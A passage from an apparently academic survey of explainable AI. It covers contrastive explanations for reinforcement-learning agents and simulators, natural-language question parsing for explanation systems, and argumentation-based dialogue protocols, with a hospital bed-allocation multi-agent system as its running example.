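A planner can work out alternatives because its model describes what each action does. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) uses a ladder with three levels of causal ability: seeing, doing and imagining. It places Krarup and colleagues' method at the top because the robot must review its plan and imagine acting differently.

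Agents trained by reinforcement learning often lack such a model. They learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, which produces a policy that selects an action for each situation. The policy is often a neural network with no readable goals or rules. To answer "why not something else?", developers have to add a description of what the actions do.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, added a causal graph, which they called an action influence model. Its nodes are features of the situation, and each arrow is labelled with the action that makes one feature affect another. This is part of the graph for an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II:

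```
workers --[build supply depot]--> supply depots
supply depots, barracks --[train units]--> army size
army size --[attack]--> enemy units and buildings destroyed
```

People draw the arrows in the causal graph. While the agent trains, a program uses the agent's recorded experience to learn equations for how much each action changes each feature.

For a "why" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the outcomes that bring reward. To keep the answer short, it reports only the first and last steps of this chain. One such answer is that the agent built a supply depot to have more supply depots, and ultimately to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

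For a "why not" question, the program also follows the chain for the alternative. It uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which the agent would have chosen that alternative, and reports how they differ from the actual situation. Suppose the user asks why the agent didn't build barracks. The agent has one supply depot, and the program estimates that barracks would be the right choice with three. The published answer says that building a supply depot is more desirable "to have more Supply Depots". Including the two numbers would make the answer more useful, because the user could then tell when the agent was likely to switch to barracks.

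Madumal and colleagues tested how well the equations predicted the agent's next action. With linear regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and 83.8% in a pole-balancing task. Accuracy was between 68% and 70% in three other tasks, and 56.9% for a two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method wasn't designed for.

When the equations often predict the wrong action, their explanation of why the agent acted deserves little trust. Good predictions are encouraging, but they don't prove that the policy uses the same causes as the graph, which describes how the game works. The method also assumes that the agent acts to bring about rewarded outcomes, so even if the policy had learned a habit that served no purpose, its explanation would include one.

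The answers also depend on whoever draws the graph, because they can't mention a cause that person left out. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later extension that handles continuous actions and doesn't need a causal structure in advance. This saves work, but a program that learns the graph from misleading data can also get an arrow wrong.

### Simulating alternatives on demand

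Developers who have a simulator can test an alternative by simulating it. In 2025, two research teams used language models to turn users' questions into simulations.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, which explains the decisions of self-driving vehicles. A language model can send four kinds of command to a driving simulator: add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently, or look up what one was doing at a certain time. The simulator runs the changed scene and returns the results as text. The model then drafts an explanation and chooses another command, repeating this for up to ten rounds before it writes the final answer.

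In one scene, vehicle 0 moves into the left lane and the user asks why. When the simulator removes vehicle 1, or stops it from merging, vehicle 0 no longer needs to change lanes. When vehicle 1 merges and vehicle 0 has to stay in its lane, vehicle 0 slows down significantly. The answer is therefore that vehicle 0 changed lanes to avoid vehicle 1 and keep its speed. The simulations provide evidence for this explanation, which a language model might have guessed from the original scene alone.

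Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios, with and without the simulator, and had another language model judge the explanations. With the simulator, correctness scores rose for all five models, from 3.59 to 4.23 out of 5 for the highest scorer. The judge also used the explanations to predict what the vehicle would do next. With the simulator, its predictions became more accurate for two models' explanations and less accurate for the other three, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Each accuracy figure had a standard error of about 11 points.

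The comparison gives AXIS an advantage. For each question, the researchers used its best explanation from any round, picked using the judge's own scores, while the models without the simulator got only one attempt. Some of the improvement in correctness could therefore come from having more attempts. The researchers plan a test with people.

AXIS also had an ideal simulator. The original scenes took place in simulation, and the other vehicles followed known planning algorithms, so the simulator could predict their reactions accurately. On a real road, a human driver might not react as the simulator predicts, and AXIS could then give a confident explanation based on events that would not have happened.

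### Asking about a style or a strategy

A user may ask why an agent didn't take a different general approach, without having a particular alternative action in mind. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handles such questions for a learned controller that sets the voltage of two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at the right level. GPT-4.1 selects an explanation tool for each question, and it selected correctly 96.7% of the time in the researchers' test.

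An operator can ask about three kinds of alternative:

- a different action, held for a chosen period
- a different style, such as more aggressive or more conservative control
- a different strategy, such as a simple controller that switches the pumps between two settings.

When a user asks about a different strategy, one language-model agent writes code for it, another checks that the code matches the request, and a third suggests corrections if something goes wrong. The simulator then shows the water levels and rewards that would have followed.

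For a different style, the program adjusts the controller's actions with a formula:

a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ is the original action at time t, a′ₜ is the adjusted one, and α controls how quickly the adjusted actions follow the original ones. For example, if the controller raises a voltage from 4 to 8 and keeps it there, the conservative version (α = 0.5) goes to 6 and then 7, while the aggressive version (α = 1.5) jumps to 10 before coming back down.

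This gives "conservative" an exact meaning, but the operator may mean something else. An operator worried about a tank overflowing might mean keeping the water low, and would then get an accurate simulation of an alternative they hadn't asked about. The formula only makes the changes more gradual, which could cause an overflow if the controller needed to cut the flow quickly.

Other methods keep the policy fixed and look for a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. They suit questions such as "How full would the tank have to be for you to slow the pump?" According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied these methods only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

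Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may not be available in practice, in which case the agent's records can sometimes help. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes one method that reports an action's probability of success and another that calculates statistics from similar past cases. Records help less with alternatives the agent has rarely tried, which may be the ones users ask about.

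### Alternatives the model cannot express

Krarup and colleagues require the user and the planner to share a vocabulary of actions and objects. In the warehouse, a user might ask why pallet 1 takes so long to get from shelf 3 to shelf 6. The planning model has no term for the time between two actions, so the program can't turn this question into a single constraint. The user can approximate it by asking several questions that move the loading and unloading closer together in time.

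More questions won't help if the model doesn't include what the user is asking about. An operator might ask the bed assistant, "Why not wait until patient5 goes home?" If the optimiser works only with the patients and beds on the ward now, it can't represent a bed that becomes free tomorrow, and the assistant should say that it can't test this. TalkToAgent similarly returns an error when a request is outside the scope of its tools.

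It would be worse for the assistant to replace the question with one it can answer. It might test a plan that leaves patient8 without a bed, find that this breaks a rule, and tell the operator that waiting is impossible. The assistant can state the alternative it tested so that the operator can see it isn't the one they asked about: "I checked what would happen if patient8 had no bed at all."

Developers could add expected discharge times to the optimiser's data, but the answer would then depend on those estimates. If patient5 is due to leave at ten but similar patients often leave at four, the assistant could run the optimiser once with each time. If waiting works only when patient5 leaves at ten, the operator needs to know that before deciding.

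## Connecting the agent to a chat or voice channel

Before the bed assistant can look up a proof or test an alternative, other software must turn the operator's sentence into a request that specifies the right operation, bed and patient.

### From Dialogflow to the agents and back

Dial4JaCa turns the user intent and the details that Dialogflow extracts, called entities, into a belief for every agent that watches for requests. If an operator wants a bed for patient8, the new belief looks roughly like this:

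```
request("id-57", "Get Suggestion", [param("patient", "patient8")], [])
```

The four parts are an identifier for the reply, the user intent, the entities, and the contexts, which are notes about the conversation so far. The belief triggers a plan in the communication agent, so developers program replies the same way as the agent's other behaviour.

Engelmann includes logs of the system. In one session with invented patients, an operator asks for a bed for Marisa da Costa. The communication agent passes the request to the assistant, which queries the optimiser. The optimiser picks bed 402b, and the assistant suggests it and asks whether to confirm. When the operator declines, Dialogflow matches the reply to a separate user intent, "Get Suggestion - no", and the cancellation passes through the assistant and the optimiser to a database agent. The agents exchange 12 messages in all. Dialogflow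 can use contexts to work out which question a bare "no" answers.

Dialogflow waits only a limited time for a reply. If the agents are slow, Dial4JaCa triggers the same user intent again, which gives them more time without the user noticing. Dialogflow allows this three times in a row, which was enough in Engelmann's tests. It might not be enough for a contrastive question that requires running the optimiser again, since finding the best allocation can take extremely long. Developers can give the optimiser a time limit, after which it returns the best allocation it has found.

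The design accepts speech as well as text, though the version that hospital staff tried had no voice input. Speech would add another source of mistakes, since "101b" and "101d" sound alike. Developers can also replace Dialogflow with Rasa, an open-source alternative, by using a project called Rasa4JaCa to connect it to the agents. A hospital could run Rasa on its own servers if it didn't want to send patients' names to Google.

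### Why each user has a communication agent

Separate agents make it easier to keep track of who is speaking, although a single agent could handle everyone's messages. In a log from a later trial with real hospital data, an operator asks to put patient 2044429 in bed 3132, and the assistant replies that the bed is unsuitable. When the operator insists, the assistant refuses because operators lack the authority to override the rules. A nurse then registers an exception through another communication agent, and when the operator asks again, the assistant accepts the bed. If both people had shared one agent, the assistant would have needed another way to tell who had made the exception.

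This protects the rules only if the right person is using each agent. If a nurse leaves a session open on a shared computer, the next person to use it can make exceptions too.

Separate agents can also adapt answers to each user's profile, but the communication agent in the session about Marisa da Costa passed on the assistant's finished sentence unchanged.

*XAgent*, by Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, describes a 2024 chatbot that explains credit predictions and separates its users in a similar way. The chatbot creates a new agent for each session, with its own memory of the conversation, while all sessions share the components that interpret questions and compute explanations.

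### Menus and trained intents

The simplest way to avoid misreading a question is to offer a menu. Users of the nurse scheduler described earlier fill in a question template, so the program doesn't have to infer what they mean. But they can ask only the questions on the menu, and a menu that covered every likely question would be slow to search.

Trained intents, which Dialogflow uses, let people ask in their own words. Developers write a few example phrases for each intent, and a classifier learns to match new phrases to the intents. The list of possible requests is still fixed, and the classifier can pick the wrong intent.

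In *From Black Boxes to Conversations*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2022) trained two standard text classifiers on a small set of questions about machine-learning models, with 329 phrasings in 52 groups. One put 57% of the test questions in the right group, and the other 61%. Dialogflow has its own classifier, which may do better.

### Matching against a bank of questions

The same researchers got better results by comparing the meanings of sentences. They had the language model GPT-3 paraphrase 73 questions from Liao and colleagues' question bank. Seven people with a background in machine learning rated how close the paraphrases were to the originals, and the researchers kept those with an average rating of at least 4 out of 6. The result is the XAI (explainable AI) question phrase bank.

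Suppose a user asks, "How could I change only Occupation to get >50K?" The program first replaces the specific terms with placeholders, which gives "How could I change only `<feature>` to get `<class>`?" It then converts the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network uses these numbers to pick a reference question.

This method was right for 72% of questions. Training the network without the paraphrases lowered this to 55%. On the 23 reference questions that require an explanation method, and not just a stored fact, accuracy was 85%, although the network had only 14 groups to choose from.

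These figures measure how well the program recognises questions, not whether it can answer them. For example, the bank includes "What are the top rules it uses?", for which the researchers found no suitable method. The bank also focuses on predictions, as the original question bank did, so it has no match for a nurse's question about when patient8 moved into 201a.

### Parsing questions into a small language

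People often combine several requests in one question, and developers can't write a user intent for every combination. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that instead translates questions into a small query language with 24 operations. If a user asks how important body mass index is for predictions about people over 30, one operation selects those people and another ranks the importance of body mass index for them.

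The bed assistant has no such language, but its developers could define one. "Which free beds would suit patient2 if he needed semi-intensive care?" might become:

```
filter(beds, free) and change(patient2, care, semi_intensive)
    and suitable(patient2)
```

TalkToModel's language can express 30 of the 31 types of question that Slack and colleagues took from the question bank. Its parser, a language model called T5, translates users' questions into queries. To create training data for the parser, a program fills in templates with names from a dataset, producing 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries.

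The researchers tested the parser on questions that they had written and crowd workers had rephrased. It produced exactly the right query for 63.5% of questions about credit, 66.4% about reoffending and 76.8% about diabetes. When a question needed a combination of operations that was not in the training data, accuracy fell to 44.6%, 24.1% and 51.2%. The parser therefore couldn't reliably translate many questions that the language could express.

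Later parsers have done better. *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with 31 operations and tested seven language models. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored highest, getting 93.8% of the queries exactly right. It first picked the operation, then used examples of that operation to fill in the details, and a separate step checked that the query followed the expected template. Without this check, the same model scored 68.1%. Copying the query of the most similar training question scored 44.3%.

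The queries still get details wrong. For the request "Top 3 important features for id 3!", none of the queries that Wang and colleagues reproduce is entirely correct. Some specify an explanation method, such as LIME, that the user had not mentioned. That mistake may do little harm, but in a hospital, a query could omit the patient or specify the wrong one.

### Letting a language model choose a function

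Developers can also give a language model descriptions of the available explanation functions and let it choose one. In Kim and colleagues' system for the water tanks, GPT-4.1 chooses among five functions. The researchers wrote 90 questions, and the model picked the right function for 97.5% of them when the prompt included a few examples, slightly above the 96.7% mentioned earlier. Without examples, it scored 96.6%, and the smallest model tested scored 85.0%.

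Most mistakes involved requests for a different style of control, such as "keep the same action". Other functions could have handled some of these requests, so a choice counted as wrong might still have led to a useful answer.

| Method | What the program chooses from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers, 2022 (Nguyen and colleagues) | 52 groups of questions | 57% and 61% |
| Phrase bank, 2022 (Nguyen and colleagues) | 52 groups of questions | 72% |
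| TalkToModel, 2022 (Slack and colleagues) | Combinations of 24 operations | 63.5% to 76.8% |
| CoXQL, 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | 31 operations and their details | 93.8% |
| Function selection, 2025 (Kim and colleagues) | 5 functions | 97.5% |

The improvement is real but smaller than it looks in the table, because the tasks differ. Choosing one of five functions is much easier than writing a complete query, and CoXQL leaves out questions that chain several operations together, which TalkToModel's parser handled worst. The test questions came from researchers, crowd workers and language models. People working on a ward may be vaguer, or may ask for things no function covers.

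Function selection is probably the easiest method to extend. To let the bed assistant compare two beds, developers would write and describe a new function, without collecting example phrases. Language models have improved a great deal since Kim and colleagues' test in September 2025, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes on clearly worded questions, though it could still misinterpret a question with two reasonable readings.

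### Keeping the chatbot and the ontology consistent

In the bed-allocation system, Dialogflow stores the user intents and entities, while the agents have their own plans and ontology, so developers have to make the names match. If someone renames "Get Suggestion" in Dialogflow, requests still reach the agents, but a plan written for the old name no longer handles them. If the hospital adds a new level of care to the ontology but not to Dialogflow, the assistant can reason about it but may not recognise it in a question.

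*Integrating Ontologies and Cognitive Conversational Agents in On2Conv* (Namakizadeh Esfahani, Engelmann and colleagues, 2023) calls this manual work tedious and error-prone. The On2Conv tool generates the user intents for Dialogflow and a skeleton of the agent's program from a domain ontology, so both start with the same names. Developers still have to fill in the skeleton, and when the ontology changes, they need a way to update the generated parts without losing their own code.

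TalkToModel applies a similar idea to datasets. It builds both its query language and its parser's training questions from the names of a dataset's features.

Using the same names throughout the software doesn't help if people use other words. A nurse might ask for "an ordinary bed" when the ontology has only "Minimal-Care". The phrase-bank program has the same weakness because it assumes users type feature names exactly as they appear in the dataset. Developers can list synonyms or use a language model to interpret unfamiliar words. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 filled in every function's details correctly, including when it had to turn words like "aggressive" into suitable numerical settings.

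### Checking the agents' messages as they talk

Even if Dialogflow interprets a message correctly, the agents can mishandle it. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) adds a program that checks the agents' messages while the system runs. It copies each message, with its sender, receiver and type, to a monitor. The monitor compares the sequence of messages with rules developers wrote in a formal language. If a message breaks a rule, RV4JaCa notifies an agent that warns the others. Developers decide how the agents should recover.

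One of the two published rules stops the operator from changing the subject halfway through a task. After the assistant has checked an operator's bed plan and reported the result, the operator must choose one of four responses:

- allocate all the patients anyway
- allocate only those whose beds passed the check
- allocate none of them
- ask for an optimised plan instead.

"Why?" is not on the list, so an operator who asked for an explanation before deciding would break the rule. Developers of an explainable agent would need to add it to the list.

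The other rule requires an agent to answer each question before any other message follows. Taken literally, the rule would prevent the agents from consulting each other. In the session about Marisa da Costa, the assistant had to question the optimiser before it could answer the operator. The monitor would have to track each pair of agents separately to allow this.

A corrected version would have been useful in another session from Engelmann's thesis, where the operator accepts an optimised allocation but the agents get an error when they try to save it. The assistant has no plan for handling the error message, and the log contains no reply to the operator before the operator's next request. The monitor could have flagged the unanswered question at that point, but in the hospital trials RV4JaCa only recorded the messages.

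RV4JaCa also can't detect when Dialogflow has misread a question. The agents still receive a properly formed request and answer it in the proper order, so the exchange breaks no rule.

### True answers to the wrong question

Suppose an operator asks, "Why didn't you put patient8 in 103a?" If the developers haven't defined a user intent for comparing beds, Dialogflow might match the question to the closest one, which is for explaining whether a bed is suitable. The assistant might then reply that 103a is suitable for patient8 because the gender, age group, speciality and level of care all match. The proof is correct, but the operator still doesn't know why the optimiser chose 201a, and might conclude that the assistant now recommends 103a.

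A parser that can produce only valid queries has the same problem. TalkToModel's parser works this way to prevent queries that won't run, so when it misparses a question, the user gets a real result for a different query and no error message.

One remedy is to restate the question in the answer. In the log from the trial with real data, the assistant at one point replies only, "Yes, this bed is suitable." If Dialogflow had picked out the wrong patient, the operator couldn't have noticed from this reply. "Bed 3132 is suitable for patient 2044429" would have revealed the mistake and is only a few words longer. TalkToModel's replies restate the group of people that the query selected, such as those over 30.

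The restatement has to come from the query the program ran. If a language model rewrote the answer to fit the user's original words, it could hide a misreading of the question.

The assistant can also ask for clarification before it answers. The phrase-bank program asks the user to rephrase a question if the probability of its best match is below 50%. XAgent instead lists the five closest reference questions and offers more if none fits. It also asks for missing details, such as which feature the user means. Choosing from a list is probably easier than rephrasing, since users don't know what wording the program can match.

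Asking only when the classifier assigns a low probability won't catch every mistake, because it can assign a high probability to the wrong question. Raising the threshold would catch more, but it would also interrupt people whose questions the program had classified correctly. The assistant could ask more often when a mistake would matter more, since misreading an instruction could put a patient in the wrong bed, while misreading a "why" question might waste a minute. In the session about Marisa da Costa, the assistant asked for confirmation before it made the allocation.

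If no available function can answer the question, the assistant should decline. XAgent instead passes questions about terminology to the language model Llama 2. Its developers accept that the model may make things up, because they prefer an inaccurate answer to none. That would be a poor policy for questions about a patient's bed. A better reply to the operator's question about 103a would be, "I can't compare beds, but I can check whether 103a is suitable for patient8."

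## Handling follow-up questions, challenges and disagreement

When the assistant rejects a bed, the operator may ask for more detail, dispute a fact or suggest another bed, and each requires a different response. Developers can define the responses in a dialogue protocol, a set of rules for which moves each participant may make and when. Gilbert had no data to support the idea that systems and users should build explanations together, but researchers have since studied transcripts of people doing so.

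### How people explain things to each other

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 398 explanation dialogues. The largest group, 145 dialogues, came from supreme court transcripts. The others came from journalists' interviews, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, and conversations with chatbots. The researchers labelled each part of a transcript, for example as a *why* question, an explanation or an argument, and built a model from the order in which the labels occurred:

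- A dialogue can begin with a question, an explanation nobody asked for, or an argument.
- After a question, the explainer gives an explanation or asks what the explainee means.
- After an explanation, the explainee can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it.
- A follow-up question leads to a further explanation, and this loop can repeat.
- A dispute starts an argument inside the explanation. The explainer can agree or give a counterargument, and the explanation resumes when the argument ends.

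A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

Arguments occurred in all the dialogues between people except the Reddit sessions, but the chatbot transcripts contained hardly any. People may not care to argue with a machine, or those chatbots may have been unable to argue back. Lawyers, judges and journalists also challenge people as part of their work, so arguments may be less common on a hospital ward.

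To check the model, the researchers asked 14 people to play Ticket to Ride, a game in which players compete to claim train routes. An agent used the opponent's eye movements to predict which routes the opponent would claim, and explained its predictions in a chat window. The players didn't know that a person was wording the agent's messages. In one dialogue, the agent predicts that the opponent will extend a route to Kansas City. The player asks about Pittsburgh, gets an explanation, and then objects that the opponent is heading for El Paso. The agent agrees, because the opponent is now looking there.

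Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the person behind the agent was following the model, so only the players could depart from it, and the model allows most of what a player would naturally do.

The five that did not fit are more informative. Madumal and colleagues attribute them to overlapping moves, as when a player asks a follow-up question and then starts an argument without waiting for the answer. People can easily do this in a chat window, and a nurse in a hurry probably would. The RV4JaCa monitor would flag this as an error, because its rule requires an agent to answer each question before any other message follows.

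### The five moves in MAIDS

Madumal and colleagues' model doesn't track what each participant has agreed to, because this wasn't observable in the transcripts. The MAIDS protocol does, in a commitment store, a public record of what each participant has asserted or accepted. Engelmann and colleagues use five basic moves:

| Move | What the speaker does | What the move adds to the speaker's store |
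|---|---|---|
| Assert | Makes a claim and commits to defending it | The claim |
| Accept | Agrees with someone else's claim | The claim |
| Question | Asks for information, or for the reasons behind a claim | Nothing |
| Challenge | Requires someone to support a claim they made | Nothing |
| Justify | Gives the support for a challenged claim | All the facts and rules in the support |

An agent may assert a claim only if it has an acceptable argument for it. The agent can also use other participants' commitments in its arguments. If the assistant justifies a claim by saying that patient5 is in room 202, the operator's agent can rely on that fact from then on.

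The protocol has no move for withdrawing a claim. If the operator proposes bed 203b and later drops the idea, the proposal stays in the operator's store. Facts can also become false, for instance when a patient goes home. Developers would need to add a way to withdraw claims, or the agents could keep using commitments that nobody still holds.

### Opening a subdialogue about the ontology

Sometimes a challenged claim rests on something in the ontology, such as a bed's age group. The agents can then pause the main dialogue and discuss that point in a subdialogue. This is the rule for relations between two things:

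```
f ∈ δj     R(t1, t2) ∈ f     o ⊢ R(t1, t2)
-----------------------------------------------------
challenge(i, j, f)  -->  ontoargsubdlg(j, *, R(t1, t2))
```

The conditions above the line are that agent *j* has a formula *f* among its facts and rules (δ), that *f* contains a relation *R* between two things, and that the ontology *o* supports this relation. If agent *i* challenges *f*, agent *j* may open a subdialogue about whether the relation holds. The asterisk means the message goes to everyone in the dialogue. A similar rule covers class membership, such as whether something is a hospital bed.

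The subdialogue uses the same five moves but has its own commitment stores. The main dialogue resumes only when the subdialogue ends. In the bed example, the assistant opens a subdialogue as soon as the rules allow. Engelmann and colleagues would like future agents to plan when a subdialogue is worthwhile.

### The dispute over bed 202b

In Engelmann's sample dialogue, an operator looks for a bed for patient8. The assistant reports that bed 203b is free, but a nurse refuses it because patient8 needs the smallest room with the fewest occupied beds. The operator then suggests the bed that patient6 left the day before. The database agent identifies it as bed 202b, and the ontology agent finds it unsuitable.

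When the operator challenges this, the assistant opens a subdialogue and gives everyone the reasons described earlier: patient8 is an adult, and 202b counts as an adolescent bed because of patient5.

The nurse doesn't dispute these facts but asserts the exception for patient8 as a new rule. The assistant passes the rule to the ontology agent, which still finds the bed unsuitable. When the operator challenges this too, the assistant cites the mismatch in the type of care, which violates one of the nurse's own conditions. Everyone accepts that bed 202b is unsuitable, and the assistant closes the subdialogue.

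Back in the main dialogue, the assistant offers to suggest another bed. The optimiser can't find one that satisfies the nurse's request for a small room, so the assistant asks whether it may use the exception. The nurse agrees, and the optimiser recommends 201a. The operator books it for patient8, who will leave the operating room between 19:00 and 20:30.

The operator had asked only the assistant, but the nurse could step in because the subdialogue included everyone. On a busy ward, this could send nurses a message whenever an operator asks why. Engelmann suggests letting a subset of the agents hold a subdialogue. This would reduce the interruptions, but somebody would have to decide in advance whose knowledge might matter.

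The assistant was also right to ask before reusing the exception. The nurse had offered it for one room, but the rule the agents recorded covers any bed for patient8. Someone who makes an exception in conversation may not realise how widely the program will apply it.

When a subdialogue ends in agreement, the agents add the agreed claim to the main commitment store. Engelmann and colleagues note that the agents can then delete the subdialogue's own stores to save computation. But an explainable agent should keep those stores, because they hold the reasons for the claim. Without them, if someone on the next shift asks why patient8 didn't get 202b, the main store will show only that everyone agreed it was unsuitable.

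### When nobody gives way

Suppose patient5 is 17, and the nurse's agent uses an ontology in which adulthood begins at 16. The agent concludes that 202b is a bed for adults, while the assistant still concludes that it is for adolescents. Neither can persuade the other, so the subdialogue fails. The main dialogue resumes with its commitment stores unchanged, and the participants can keep discussing where to put patient8. They might agree to reject 202b because of its level of care, which would make its age group irrelevant.

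If the age group does matter, the protocol doesn't determine whose view prevails. In the trial with real hospital data, this depended on the participants' roles. After an exception was made for patient 2044429, the operator asked why the bed was now suitable, and the assistant answered that a manager had made an exception. The answer is faithful but leaves out the manager's reason, which the log doesn't contain.

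The rules for ending a subdialogue also don't cover the case where an agent can't prove the claim or its opposite, which happens easily in OWL. A subdialogue succeeds if every agent's ontology supports the claim, or if every agent's ontology supports its opposite, and it fails if one supports the claim and another supports the opposite. Engelmann and colleagues say the agents can check their commitment stores instead of their ontologies. This helps because an undecided agent can accept a claim if it has no argument against it.

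### Disagreements about what someone wants

Participants can also disagree about what someone believes, wants or intends. In the sample dialogue, the assistant records that the nurse wants a small room for patient8. If the operator's agent had no such record, it could challenge the assistant's belief about the nurse, and the two could discuss it in a separate subdialogue.

Engelmann and colleagues distinguish these cases by whose beliefs or desires the two agents disagree about. If they are those of one of the two, that agent can just state them. If they are a third agent's, the two have to argue about them. The rules assume that every agent knows its own beliefs and desires perfectly. This is reasonable for a BDI agent, whose goals are explicit, but a nurse's communication agent has to work out what the nurse wants from a few typed messages.

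MAIDS formalises these subdialogues, but the case study didn't use them, so nobody has shown that they work on a ward. Engelmann adds that there are few argumentation schemes for such disputes. The agents would need schemes for arguing about what people want, based on what they say and do.

### A protocol that makes the explainer defend itself

Castagna, McBurney and Parsons (2024), in *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue*, treat an explanation as a claim that the explainer must defend. The explainer first states an explanation, which the explainee then denies or asks about. The two take turns making statements, asking questions or issuing denials, and either can concede or reject a point.

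The explainer carries the burden of proof and has to answer every objection. The explainee has more freedom and can concede one point and then raise another. If either of them concedes and leaves, the other wins. The dialogue is a draw if one of them leaves after rejecting the other's last point.

In the paper's example, an explainer predicts rain because it is windy and dark clouds are coming. When the explainee objects that it is sunny, the explainer cites a television forecast. The explainee replies that the channel is unreliable, especially about the weather. If the explainer concedes this, the explainee wins. A concession shows that the explainer's argument has failed, but its conclusion may still be true.

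Castagna and colleagues prove that the explainer wins or draws exactly when the initial explanation belongs to an admissible set of arguments, meaning a set whose members don't attack one another and together counter every attack on any of them. An explanation that meets this condition can be defended against the available objections, but it may still be false, and a particular explainee may not know which objections to raise.

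The protocol suits an operator who suspects that a decision is wrong, but it suits a newcomer less well because the explainee must open with an objection or a question and has no way to simply say "thanks". It also assumes that the participants already agree on the ontology, including the state of the world. They would therefore have to settle the dispute over 202b's age group beforehand, whereas MAIDS has subdialogues for it. The weather example itself breaks this assumption, since the two people disagree about whether it is windy.

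### Asking for details, definitions and alternatives

Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2024), in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, describe a dialogue that explains a classifier's output. It gives users more ways to ask questions but fewer ways to argue. A user can ask why the classifier chose one category or why it didn't choose another. The user can also ask what a term in an explanation means, what numerical range it covers, or whether there is an alternative explanation. At the end, the user accepts or rejects the classifier's output.

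In the running example, the program classifies a beer as a Blanche, a pale wheat beer, because it is pale and not very bitter. The user asks what bitterness is and gets a definition. The user then asks why the beer isn't a stout and learns that it would be one if it were black and very bitter. "High" bitterness means a value from 47 to 250.

The program keeps several lists of what the user can still ask. It removes a term used in an explanation once it has defined it, and a category once it has explained why it didn't choose that category. A separate list holds the explanations the user hasn't rejected, so at the end of the dialogue it shows which ones satisfied this user. A grammar, like that of a programming language, defines the permitted sequences, so a program can check whether a dialogue is valid.

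An alternative explanation isn't necessarily better than the first. When the user asks why the beer isn't a porter, the program says it would be if it were brown. When the user asks for another explanation, the program says the beer would be a porter if it were brown and had "session" strength, meaning it was fairly weak. If the first answer was right, the condition about strength is unnecessary.

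Asking for an alternative could still have revealed the second problem with bed 202b sooner. But Stepin and colleagues' dialogue wouldn't have let the nurse make an exception, because users can't add facts or rules.

### Finding where two accounts diverge

Dennis and Oren designed a dialogue for BDI agents in which the user and the agent compare their accounts of what happened until they find a difference. This is useful when a user is surprised but doesn't know what to ask. For example, an operator might assume bed 103a was free when the assistant made its suggestion, while the assistant believed it was occupied. Finding that difference would explain the suggestion and might reveal an error in the hospital's records.

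Castagna and colleagues point out that the properties established for this protocol are specific to it, whereas theirs concern explanations in general. The narrower focus helps because a BDI agent has definite beliefs and plans for the user to compare. The protocol would be less useful for the optimiser, which has neither.

### Keeping track of what the explainee can follow

The operator may fail to understand an answer rather than dispute it. *Providing personalized Explanations* (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2023) proposes a way for an agent to learn what a user can understand and choose its next explanation accordingly.

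One approach represents an explanation as a tree, with starting facts at the top and a conclusion at the bottom. A user understands the explanation if they can justify every starting fact and every step. After each explanation, the user marks each statement 1 if they can justify or follow it and 0 if they can't. If a conclusion gets a 0 although everything it depends on got a 1, the agent learns that the user can't follow that step. If something it depends on also got a 0, the agent learns nothing about the step.

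This is how it might work for bed 101b, if the operator accepts all the starting facts but doesn't see why one bed should affect a whole room:

| Conclusion | Operator's mark | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|
| 101a is a semi-intensive bed | 1 | The operator can follow this step |
| Room 101 is semi-intensive | 0 | The operator can't follow the step from bed to room |
| 101b is a semi-intensive bed | 0 | Nothing about this step |
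| 101b is unsuitable for patient2 | 0 | Nothing about this step |

The agent can now explain the difficult step in more detail or find another route to the same conclusion. It excludes any explanation that contains something it knows the user can't justify or follow. Among the rest, it picks the one with the fewest facts and steps it is unsure about. If there is a tie, it picks the one with the fewest steps.

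In the paper's example, a chatbot tells a sick user to drink more water because illness causes fluid loss. The user accepts that they are sick but doesn't understand why illness causes fluid loss. Explaining this would take too long, so the chatbot instead says that being sick makes people thirsty, and thirsty people should drink.

Luo and colleagues prove that such a conversation can end with the user understanding the claim if the agent has at least one explanation this user can follow. The proof also assumes truthful feedback and a finite number of explanations. The bed assistant may not meet the main condition, because its ontology contains the rule that a room takes its level of care from its beds but no reason for it. An operator who questions that rule will soon exhaust the assistant's explanations.

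Giving this feedback also takes a lot of effort. The proof for 101b has eleven facts and four conclusions, and few operators would mark all fifteen. The assistant could instead treat the sentence the operator asks about as a 0 and provisionally treat everything before it as a 1. Gilbert observed that people similarly presume their listeners know enough until the listeners object. The assistant's guesses would sometimes be wrong, because an operator may not ask about a sentence that is unclear.

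A person can understand an explanation without accepting it. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a driver explains that they were speeding to get to a party, and a police officer understands the explanation but rejects it as an excuse. Their method doesn't yet handle such cases, whereas in MAIDS the officer could reply with an argument.

### Formal protocols or free conversation

A formal protocol can guarantee that a challenge gets a proper reply. In MAIDS, an agent must be able to support any claim it makes if challenged. The other agents can see the support, and a monitor can check whether the agent has replied. A language model chatting freely has no such obligation, and could change the subject or give a different reason from the one it gave earlier.

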